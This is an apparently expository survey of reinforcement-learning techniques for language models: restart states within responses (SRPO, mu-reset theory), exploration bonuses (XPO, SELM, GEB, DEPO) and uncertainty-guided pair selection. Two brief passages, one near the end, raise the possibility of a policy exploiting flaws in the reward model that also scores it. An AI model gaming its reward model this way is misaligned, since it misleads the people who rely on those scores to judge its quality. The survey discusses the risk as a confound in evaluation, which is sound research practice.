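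A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much a reliable checker can make up for bad guidance. The guidance was wrong for three of the eight kinds of hard decision. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, while a method that accepted guided answers only if they passed the checker solved 99.5%. It accepted an average of 7.4 guided answers per run, which was enough because the same decisions came up in many problems. If the checker had passed wrong answers, a few of them could have affected just as many problems.

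Beliaev says the adaptive method requires a reliable checker whose scores are nearly binary, either right or wrong, and did not test the method on noisy rewards. With graded scores, it would also be harder to tell when a reset is needed, because training doesn't visibly stall.

People could partly replace the checker by comparing responses that continue from a prefix with responses the same policy writes from the prompt alone. If they usually prefer the continuations, the prefix helps the current policy. But they can't tell from this comparison whether an even better response would need a different opening.

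## Which states are worth restarting from?

A 500-token response offers about 500 starting points, but the policy may learn very little by training from many of them. DR-PO cuts each stored summary at a uniformly random point, regardless of how much the policy can learn from there. In the summary "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", a cut after "cycling to the" leaves almost nothing to learn, because nearly every continuation begins with "beach". If the cut comes after "Going on my", continuations can still differ in whether they mention that this is a first date.

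### Conservative policy iteration

Most theory about restarts builds on conservative policy iteration, the algorithm for which Kakade and Langford proposed their restart distribution. One round works as follows:

1. Draw a state from the restart distribution.
2. Take a random next action, let the current policy finish from there, and record the reward.
3. After many such trials, estimate which action leads to the highest average reward in each state. The policy that always takes that action is the *greedy* policy, $\pi^+$.
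4. Move the current policy a small step toward the greedy one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi^+$$

The step has to be small because the estimates describe what happens when the current policy finishes the response. If the policy changes a lot, it ends up in different states, where the estimates may be wrong. Suppose the restart states come from the policy's own responses, each response has $H$ steps, and the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1. If $A$ is the greedy policy's average advantage over those states, then

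$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \alpha H A - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 H^2$$

The best step size is $\alpha = A/H$, which guarantees an improvement of at least $A^2/2$. With $H = 10$ steps and an average advantage of $A = 0.1$, the policy moves only 1% of the way toward the greedy policy and gains at least 0.005.

### Restarting only where something can improve

That average can be small even when a few states offer large gains. Samanta and colleagues argue in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* that restarts help only at states where a better action exists. They call a state improvable if some action raises the expected reward by at least a threshold $\tau$.

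Suppose a share $p$ of the states the policy visits are improvable, and there is almost nothing to gain at the others. The average advantage to detect is then about $p\tau$ with random restarts and at least $\tau$ with restarts at improvable states. The random variation in rewards is about the same in both cases, and the number of samples needed scales with the inverse square of the advantage. An oracle that identifies improvable states therefore cuts the number of samples by a factor of $1/p^2$.

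At $p = 0.1$, that is a factor of 100. If 1,000 continuations from improvable states were enough, random restarts would need 100,000. The oracle would have to check about 10,000 states to find 1,000 improvable ones, so the saving depends on checks taking much less work than continuations. The guaranteed improvement per update is also five times as large at $p = 0.1$. The policy changes only in improvable states, so the states it visits shift less and it can safely take a larger step.

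The theorem covers a single update and assumes that the learner can represent the exact value of every action. The paper also proves that random restarts can't avoid the $1/p^2$ factor, but only for a learner that averages its estimates over all states. A learner that detected where rewards varied most could concentrate on those states without an oracle.

An oracle also can't make improvable states more common. In the ten-choice example, a random policy can gain at least 0.1 from a better next choice only after seven, eight or nine choices, all of them right. These states make up about 0.14% of those it visits, so an oracle would reject about 730 states for each one it accepted. If a dataset contains the right sequence, three of that sequence's ten cut points qualify. Choosing good restart states from the policy's own responses therefore can't replace a dataset when coverage is very poor.

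### Letting the model look for its own mistake

Samanta and colleagues turned the argument into two training methods for problems with checkable rewards. Both prompt the model to write its solution as a series of short reasoning steps, which are the actions. For each problem, the model makes four ordinary attempts from the prompt and four more from a state inside a failed attempt. Random-reset policy optimization (RRPO) picks that state at random. In self-reset policy optimization (SRPO), the model is told that the attempt's final answer is wrong and labels one step as the first mistake, and the new attempts start just before that step. Both methods compute GRPO advantages separately within each group of four and update only the tokens written after the restart.

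The team trained two models on 400 competition math problems, three times per method, and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored best on seven of them with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. RRPO scored about the same as GRPO overall, though its results varied widely between runs. The table gives percentages for some of the benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
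|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, competition math | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, commonsense questions | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, commonsense questions | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

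The first row is surprising because no method improved on the starting Qwen model on problems from the same source as the training set, even though SRPO raised its physics score by 19 points. Some of that gain may therefore come from the model working through questions and giving answers more reliably, rather than from finding solutions it could not find before.

On 383 programming problems, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO and ended with a higher one. The model was trained and tested on the same problems, with some of each problem's unit tests held back for the final evaluation. SRPO took about 1.5 times as long to train for the same number of updates, because it must find the error before writing new attempts. If the speedup was measured in updates, SRPO was closer to 1.3 to 2 times as fast in training time.

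The benefit of restarting depends on finding the error. Samanta and colleagues compared the restart points the trained model chose on these programming problems with the first error that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, found in the same attempts. About half of the restarts began at or before that error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after the error and so kept it in the prefix. The error may not explain the whole difference, because Claude Opus 4.5 can misidentify it and earlier restarts also leave the model more freedom. Some restarts after the error still succeeded because, unlike in the ten-choice example, a model can notice a mistake in the prefix and correct it.

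Even with SRPO, a failed attempt was often a worse place to start than the prompt. In the programming run, only 3.9% of the continuations passed at the beginning and 12.5% at the end. In 65% to 88% of the restarted groups, all four continuations had the same outcome, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, compared with 31% to 66% of the groups started from the prompt. This may be why splitting the eight attempts evenly between the prompt and restarts did better on most benchmarks than using all eight for restarts.

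### What a restart distribution has to cover

SRPO selects among states that the policy already reaches. A separate line of theory concerns what a learner can achieve when given a restart distribution, usually written $\mu$. In this setting, called $\mu$-resets, the learner can restart at any step from either the normal starting point or a state drawn at random from $\mu$.

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the quality of $\mu$ by

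$$C = \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\max_{h,\,s}\; \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s)}{\mu_h(s)}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can choose from and $d^{\pi}_h(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ at step $h$. If $C = 6$, no candidate policy visits any state more than six times as often as $\mu$ supplies it.

Good coverage allows efficient learning if the set of policies also satisfies *policy completeness*. This means that for any policy in the set and any step, the set also contains a policy that makes the best choice in every state at that step, assuming the original policy takes over afterward. Bagnell and colleagues' method, which learns backward from the last step, then needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, the number of actions and $C$.

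This is a much stronger condition than having the best policy in the set. The learner must be able to improve on its current policy in all states at once, even when that policy is still poor. A policy with separate parameters for every state could always do this. A language model's shared parameters may prevent it from making the best choice in every state, and nobody knows how close large models come to satisfying the condition.

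A good restart distribution also has to be available to the learner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct problems in which the set is complete and some distribution has a coverage of 2, but the learner isn't given that distribution. The learner then needs exponentially many samples, even if it can try any action in any state it specifies. In these problems, the useful states have to come from outside the learner, much as they come from a dataset for a language model.

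### Good coverage that teaches nothing

Without policy completeness, restarts can be useless even when $C$ is only 6. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this with a problem that works as follows:

1. A hidden code consists of $H$ two-way choices. From the normal start, entering the whole code earns a reward of 1. A mistake before the last choice leads to an off-track state, from which the expected reward is 1/2 whatever the learner does.
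2. Every candidate policy is a fixed list of choices, so it makes the same choice in every state at a given step.
3. One quarter of the restart states are on the right track, and half are off-track. The last quarter are decoys, which the learner can never reach from the normal start. In a decoy, the same choices keep the learner on track, but the final rewards are reversed, so the code earns 0 and the code with its last choice flipped earns 1.
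4. If the learner restarts at random and enters the rest of the code, its expected reward is $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.
5. If it flips the last choice, the right-track and decoy rewards swap and the average is again 1/2. Any other list of choices leads off-track and also earns 1/2 on average.

Restarts therefore reveal nothing about the code. The learner also almost never sees the same state twice, so it can't learn which states are decoys. It has to guess the code from the normal start, which takes exponentially many attempts. The set isn't complete because the best last choice on the right track is wrong in a decoy, and no fixed list of choices can end with both.

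Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, asks whether it helps if the set contains the best possible policy. The proofs, which Li obtained with GPT 5.6 Pro, show that the answer depends on the kind of coverage. If $\mu$ covers the states that any policy could visit, including policies outside the set, learning can still take exponentially many samples. In Li's construction, restarts in the second half give the same reward whatever the learner does, so the learner can't find the right ending. Without that ending, restarts in the first half are uninformative too, so the learner can't work backward from the end.

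A stronger condition, *pushforward coverage*, requires $\mu$ to cover every possible result of a single action from any state. The worst-case complexity then grows exponentially in $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$. Roughly, making the task four times as long squares the complexity instead of raising it to the fourth power. Li's algorithm achieves this by learning roughly $\sqrt{H}$ consecutive choices at a time, so errors from later steps can multiply at fewer points.

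These stronger kinds of coverage are impractical for text. For any given prefix, some policy writes it with certainty, so the coverage number is at least one divided by the probability of the rarest prefix in $\mu$. After nine two-way choices there are 512 possible prefixes, so the coverage number is at least 512. For real text it is astronomically large. A useful guarantee for language models therefore has to compare the learner with a limited set of good policies, as DR-PO's theorem does by using a single target policy.

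The negative results don't carry over directly either, because they assume the learner can't return to a particular state. With text, the learner can continue the same prefix repeatedly. In the decoy problem, it could restart just before the last choice, try both options and learn which kind of state it was in. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that combining $\mu$ with the ability to return to an exact state can remove the need for policy completeness, but their algorithm relies on pushforward coverage and on states falling into a limited number of types.

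In text, dataset openings that the policy never writes itself could act as decoys. Training from them may teach the policy behavior that works poorly after its own openings.

### Part of an expert's path can be enough

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that restarts can work without covering everything an expert does. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to reach goals in large mazes by imitating recorded expert runs. The reward came from a classifier trained to tell the robot's behavior from the expert's. They restarted the robot from states in all the runs, in only those shorter than 500 steps, or in only the longer ones. Restarting from the short runs worked about as well as restarting from the full set, but restarting from the long runs failed. States in the short runs were more concentrated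 near the goals, which may be why they were enough.

In another experiment, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the robot had to find a different way through the maze. Restarting from the expert's states failed, as did always starting from the beginning. Restarting from states on a route the robot could follow worked, but those states came from the best policy for the altered maze, which a learner wouldn't normally have. The result still supports Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' theoretical argument that restart states should cover the best policy the learner can carry out, even if an expert could do better.

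How often training restarts from each state also matters. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, used a maze where a narrow bridge crosses lava pits. They sampled restarts from 150 states recorded in only three demonstrations. Restarting more often from states where attempts ended quickly led to much faster learning than choosing states uniformly. It also beat starting near the goal and gradually spreading out, so the backward order that suits the ten-choice example isn't always best.

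Mehra and colleagues also tried fixing the weights in advance, according to how dangerous each state was for a random policy. Learning was even faster at first, but the policy later became less reliable from unfamiliar starting points. The most useful restart states changed as the policy improved.

### Preferred, rejected or self-generated responses?

None of these experiments used human preferences, so any lessons for preference data are inferred. Samanta and colleagues list rewards that no program can check as an open problem for their methods. None of the studies described here tested the choices below against one another.

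Preferred responses are the natural source of restart states when the policy rarely writes a good opening, and the results on partial restart sets suggest that a few well-chosen prefixes could be enough. But a preferred response may still be poor, since it only had to beat a worse one, and training from its opening may be wasted if the policy never learns to write such openings itself.

A rejected response can also have a good opening. If a summary starts well and then invents a detail, the most useful restart point is just before the invention, as in SRPO. However, SRPO works with answers known to be wrong, whereas a rejected response may contain no mistake, because a labeler choosing between two excellent summaries still has to reject one. Asking a model to find an error in that summary could produce an arbitrary restart point.

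The policy's own responses are useful for correcting recurring mistakes because they contain states that will come up in use, but they are a poor source of approaches the policy never produces. A reasonable starting point would be to mix prefixes of preferred responses with prefixes the policy generated, and to keep some attempts that start from the prompt, but the evidence doesn't support particular proportions.

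To choose where to restart within a response, the policy can write several continuations from each of several points and average the reward-model scores for each point. Suppose continuations of a rejected summary average 4.0 from the prompt, 4.1 after its first sentence and 1.5 after its second. The second sentence caused the drop, so the policy should restart before it. In a preferred response, a sharp rise would mark a passage that the policy doesn't usually produce on its own. Restarting after that passage teaches the policy to finish from there, while restarting before it gives the policy a chance to find the passage.

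This test is practical only for detecting large changes. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, 16 continuations from each point are enough to detect a drop of 2.6, but detecting a drop of 0.5 with moderate confidence would take about 130 continuations from each point.

Flaws in the reward model may also cause unusually high scores after a cut, so people would need to compare some of the high-scoring continuations with ordinary ones before concentrating training on restarts from that cut.

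## Can the learner seek out informative comparisons instead?

Resets change where a response begins, but two other approaches start every response from the prompt. Exploration bonuses change the training objective so that the policy generates more responses whose quality is uncertain. Pair selection takes responses the policy has already generated and picks the two whose comparison should improve the reward model most. Most of the experiments below use preference labels, which come from models rather than people.

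### Optimism

Exploration bonuses are usually based on a principle called *optimism*. When the learner is uncertain how good a response is, it assumes the response is as good as the data allows.

Suppose the labels so far indicate that the reward for the usual summary of the first-date post is between 4.8 and 5.2. An unusual summary that nobody has compared could have a reward anywhere from 1 to 7. Ordinary training keeps writing the usual summary, because its midpoint of 5 is higher than the other's 4. An optimistic learner tries the unusual one, because its upper limit of 7 is higher than the usual summary's 5.2. If the unusual summary's reward is 7, the learner has found something better. If it is 3, a few labels bring its upper limit below 5.2 and the learner returns to the usual summary.

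With a handful of options, a learner can calculate these upper limits by counting how often it has tried each one. Counting fails for text because almost every response is new. Recent methods therefore build optimism into the training loss instead of calculating a limit for each response.

### XPO: one extra term

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, adds one term to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes another, $\tilde y$. After a labeler picks the better one, the next policy minimizes

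$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

The first sum is the bonus, which runs over responses sampled from the reference policy. Minimizing it makes those responses less likely, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss over all comparisons so far, with $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ as before.

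The link between this term and optimism comes from the exact solution behind DPO. A policy that is optimal for some reward function $r$ satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy can get on prompt $x$. Averaging over the reference policy's responses gives

$$V(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] \;=\; -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \rho(y)]$$

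The left side is how much a policy could improve on the reference if $r$ were the true reward. The right side grows as the policy gives less probability to the reference's responses. So when several policies fit the labels about equally well, the bonus selects the one whose implied rewards allow the most improvement over the reference.

In the two-response problem where online DPO gets stuck, the labeler keeps comparing two copies of the worse response, so the DPO loss has no gradient. XPO's bonus still has a gradient, which lowers the probability of the worse response and makes the better one more likely. Once the policy writes the better response, the labeler compares it with the worse response from the reference policy and prefers the better one 62% of the time. The DPO loss then starts to raise the better response's probability too.

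That problem is unusually favorable to the bonus because probability taken from one response can only go to the other. If a policy had a separate score for each of a million responses, lowering the score of a common one would raise the probability of all the others by the same factor, including gibberish. The bonus pushes the policy away from familiar text, but only the labels and the policy's shared parameters determine what it writes instead.

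### What XPO's guarantee depends on

Xie and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\alpha$, the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimal KL-penalized reward by at most about

$$(V_{\max} + R)\, e^{2R}\, \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors. Here $R$ is the reward range, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $V_{\max}/\beta$ limits how far any candidate's log-probability for a response can be from the reference's. The important quantity is the *coverability*,

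$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible distribution $\mu$ would cover every candidate policy's responses. The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$ or sample from it. In the two-response problem, splitting $\mu$ evenly between the responses gives $C_{\text{cov}} \le 2$, however rarely the reference policy produces the better one. The guarantee therefore avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ in the lower bound for online DPO.

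Coverability is small only if the candidate policies have a lot in common. If they included a separate policy for each possible 40-token response, always writing that response, then with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens $C_{\text{cov}}$ would be about $10^{188}$, and the guarantee would be no better than trying every response. Nobody knows the coverability of a real language model's policies.

The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the number of rounds needed for a fixed error grow like $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 when the reward range $R$ is 1 and 485 million when it is 5. SE-POPO replaces this exponential with a polynomial. The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, which the bonus makes harder to find.

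The source of the second response also matters. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their proof allows other choices, such as drawing the second response from a random earlier policy.

### XPO's preliminary experiments

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a preference model as the labeler. The baseline was the same procedure without the bonus. The table also includes an earlier team's model, which was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt instead of the better and worse of two. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard test chat, and GSM8K tests math.

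| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO beat DPO by about two points on both chat benchmarks, but chance could explain both leads. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three or four points between runs that differ only in random seed. They also present XPO as matching the eight-response model with a quarter of the responses. This result doesn't show that the bonus saves data, because plain DPO with two responses also beat that model on Arena-Hard.

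In the version they published at a 2025 conference, Xie and colleagues leave out these experiments and describe the paper's focus as "purely theoretical". XPO is therefore best read as a theoretical result with a simple implementation. Later papers that use it as a baseline provide better evidence on its performance.

### SELM and VPO

Two other teams proposed similar bonuses within days of XPO. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, start with a reward model that must both fit the labels and give a high reward to the best response it can find. Substituting DPO's exact solution removes the separate reward model and leaves the same extra term as in XPO. Their method, SELM, replaces the reference with the latest policy after each of three rounds, so the bonus pushes the policy away from the previous policy's responses instead of the original model's.

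SELM raised length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by 16.24 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 11.75 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These gains are relative to the starting models, so they include any improvement that ordinary DPO would have produced. In the paper's direct comparisons, SELM also beat iterative DPO, which is better evidence that the bonus helps.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces VPO, a method for both online and offline training. VPO biases the reward estimate toward the responses with the highest estimated value in online training, where new labels can correct mistakes, and against them in offline training, where the dataset is fixed. The paper reports improvements on Reddit summarization and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Xie and colleagues note that VPO's guarantee depends exponentially on the KL coefficient,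 a dependence their own guarantee avoids.

### Can a bonus favor what the reference already writes?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theoretical form of these bonuses doesn't produce optimism. That form trains the reward model to fit the labels while also making the following quantity large:

$$\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\} = \beta \log Z(x)$$

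The bonus is meant to favor reward functions under which some policy would do very well. But adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises the bonus by 100 without changing the Bradley-Terry probabilities or the best policy. The bonus can therefore increase without any change in how the reward model ranks responses. Li and colleagues prove that training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

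The flaw doesn't affect the losses that SELM and XPO actually minimize. SELM's objective subtracts the reward of a reference response inside the bonus, so the extra 100 cancels, leaving the term that lowers the probability of the reference's responses. Li and colleagues accept that the implemented versions can work, but treat the difference as a practical adaptation. SELM's stated objective already includes the subtraction, so their criticism is narrower than they suggest.

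The flaw is worse with other penalties. Suppose the penalty is $\beta$ times the average of $f(u)$ over the reference's responses, where $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and the function $f$ defines the penalty. At the optimum, each response's reward is $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant. Putting this back into the expression being maximized gives

$$\text{bonus} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big] + \text{constant}$$

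| Penalty | $f(u)$ | Bonus, leaving out constants | Which policy maximizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL | $u \log u$ | none | all equally |
| Forward KL (arguments swapped) | $-\log u$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log u]$ | the reference |
| Hellinger distance | $(1-\sqrt{u})^2$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\sqrt{u}]$ | the reference |

If the reference writes one summary 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a policy that copies it gets 0 in the forward KL row and 1 in the Hellinger row. A policy that writes each summary half the time gets −0.37 and 0.89, so both bonuses discourage the policy from trying the rarer summary. The forward KL bonus is XPO's term with the sign reversed.

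### The repair

Li and colleagues keep the expression $u f'(u) - f(u)$ but allow other choices of $u$. One simple option is a function that decreases as the policy's probability of the response increases, but stays above a fixed threshold. The bonus then satisfies their condition for optimism, which is that the rarer a response is under the reference, the more the bonus favors raising its probability. They call the result the general exploratory bonus (GEB).

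With the KL penalty that most RLHF uses, $u f'(u) - f(u)$ is just $u$, so the bonus is the average of $u$ over the reference's responses. Choosing $u = 1 - \log \pi(y \mid x)$ gives exactly the term in XPO and SELM. The earlier loss was therefore sound for this penalty, and the repair adds alternatives such as $u = 1/\pi(y \mid x)$. With other penalties, the repair turns a harmful bonus into a potentially useful one.

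Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the preferences. These are win rates against each starting model on held-out prompts, using the standard KL penalty:

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| SELM | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| XPO | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| VPO | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 74.3% to 75.0% | 79.7% to 81.0% |

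The earlier bonuses beat DPO in only three of the six comparisons (SELM on Llama, and XPO and VPO on Mistral), and never by much. GEB beats DPO more consistently, but by at most 2.6 points.

The tests with other penalties support the theory better. Li and colleagues also trained with the flawed bonus, which did worse than DPO in three of four tests with the forward KL and Hellinger penalties. With the standard KL penalty, it scored the same as DPO, as the proof implies.

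Li and colleagues apply the exploration bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, so the bonus may work partly by strengthening that effect. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to exploration.

GEB had little effect on variety. Its policies produced more responses that were rare under the reference, but the share of distinct words and short phrases in their samples was at most 1.6% higher than DPO's in relative terms.

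A math experiment with checkable rewards produced a larger effect. Li and colleagues took 12,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in two attempts, and trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. Pass@16 on AIME 2025 was 23.2% with DPO and 28.2% to 29.5% with GEB. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, it was 57.8% with DPO and 64.6% to 65.8% with GEB. However, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time fails two attempts in a row 49% of the time, so many of these problems may not have been very hard for it. The results also don't include the starting model's pass@16, so they don't show whether training with GEB let the model solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

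### DEPO: a bonus built from past comparisons

XPO's bonus treats a response as unfamiliar if the reference model rarely generates it, even if labelers have already compared many similar responses. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from SELM's) propose data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO), which bases the bonus on the comparisons themselves.

DEPO describes each response by a list of 512 numbers, computed from the starting model's internal activations. The difference between two responses' lists, $\psi$, describes the pair. The method keeps a running matrix of past pairs and uses it to measure how uncertain a new pair is:

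$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^{\top}, \qquad b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $V$ invertible, and $\gamma$ scales the bonus. Suppose $\lambda = \gamma = 1$ and $\psi$ has length 1. If a pair differs in a direction that no earlier pair has covered, $b$ is 1. After 99 comparisons in that same direction, $b$ is 0.1. DEPO adds $b$ to the estimated reward gap, which gives an optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other.

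Zhang and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{dT/g}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $g$ measures how evenly the comparisons cover them. They present this as a possible improvement on the worst-case rate of $d\sqrt{T}$. But they also assume that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so $g$ can't exceed $1/d$. The two rates are equal when $g = 1/d$, and the new one is worse when $g$ is smaller. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DEPO benefits from well-spread data.

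DEPO's practical formula applies the bonus to responses that a sampling policy wrote in earlier rounds. As printed, it rewards the new policy for making those responses more likely, which is the opposite of XPO's term. Li and colleagues write SE-POPO's similar term with a minus sign. With that sign, DEPO would make the earlier responses less likely, but would reduce their probability less when $b$ is large. This would fit the stated aim of not giving up too early on poorly covered responses, so the missing sign may be a misprint, but it is unclear from the paper which version the experiments used.

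The experiments ran for three rounds. The chat columns use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a preference model as labeler. The code columns use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and show the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved on the first attempt. Preferences for code were based on how many tests each program passed.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, held-out prompts | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
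|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO comes first in every column. Its lead over the next-best method is about four points on easy and medium code problems but only 0.3 on hard ones, where exploration should matter most. The AlpacaEval scores of the three baselines match those in Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO paper to one decimal place, so these scores may not come from new runs.

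DEPO's comparisons also covered the 512 features more evenly than DPO's, scoring 0.81 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even coverage. This is direct evidence that the labeled pairs were more varied, but not that they included better kinds of response.

### Choosing which pair to label

Pair selection puts the uncertainty in the reward model and leaves the policy's objective free of any bonus. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested it at Google DeepMind with Gemma, a model with 9 billion parameters. One update works as follows:

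1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 small networks, called heads, each predict who would win in all 120 possible pairs of responses.
3. The labeler compares the pair on which the heads disagree most.
4. The reward model and the heads train on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's judgments of the labeled pair and of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It then does the same kind of training on 64 more prompts without new labels.

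The heads share most of the reward model and add less than 5% to its parameters. Each head combines a fixed random network with a trained one. Training makes the heads' predictions agree on responses similar to those labelers have compared, while the random networks make them differ on other responses. Disagreement between the heads therefore shows where the reward model lacks data.

The rule for choosing a pair is

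$$\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[P_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $P_z$ is the prediction of head $z$. Suppose four heads give the first response a 90%, 10%, 80% and 20% chance of winning. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.125, so a label would show which heads are wrong. If all four said 50%, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero. The heads would agree that the two responses are equally good, and a label would be little more than a coin flip. The rule also avoids pairs that every head considers lopsided.

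In one of the paper's examples, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. They prevented this with a small constant, $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ by

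$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Without the nudge, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a weight of +0.2 and its opponent gets −0.2. With an illustrative $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the weights are +0.25 and −0.15, so the nudge pushes good responses up more than it pushes bad ones down. Saving an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also avoided the decline, but led to worse final results.

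The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average if the samples come from the full policy. But these experiments sample only from the five likeliest tokens at each step, so the nudge steadily moves probability toward those tokens and away from ones that never appear in training. This may keep the text from degrading.

A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters. This works like gradually resetting the reference model, so the policy can move far from the starting model over time.

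### Where the tenfold saving comes from

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The offline method collects every label on the starting model's responses, trains the reward model once, and then trains the policy against it. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore combines the effects of updating online and choosing pairs.

Asghari and colleagues also ran the online method with a random pair from the 16 responses instead of the most uncertain pair. This isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well, because the rest of the procedure is nearly the same. They conclude that online updating and uncertainty-guided selection each bring large gains. They plot the methods separately but don't state how many labels each one saves, so the tenfold figure is not an estimate of what pair selection achieves alone.

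The online part combines several changes: labels come from the latest policy, the nudge prevents decline, and the policy learns from the best and worst of 16 responses. The reward model also matters, because versions that updated the policy directly from preferences, as DPO does, did better than offline training but weren't competitive with the full online method. XPO, SELM and DEPO all work without a separate reward model, so their small gains may partly reflect a weaker base method.

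The online methods need fewer labels but more computation per label. They generate 2,048 responses for every 64 labels, or about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Generating these responses is cheap compared with paying people for another 180,000 comparisons.

### Simulated labels and a projected thousandfold gain

All the preference labels in these runs came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and picked the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The same model also evaluated the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's flaws would have looked better.

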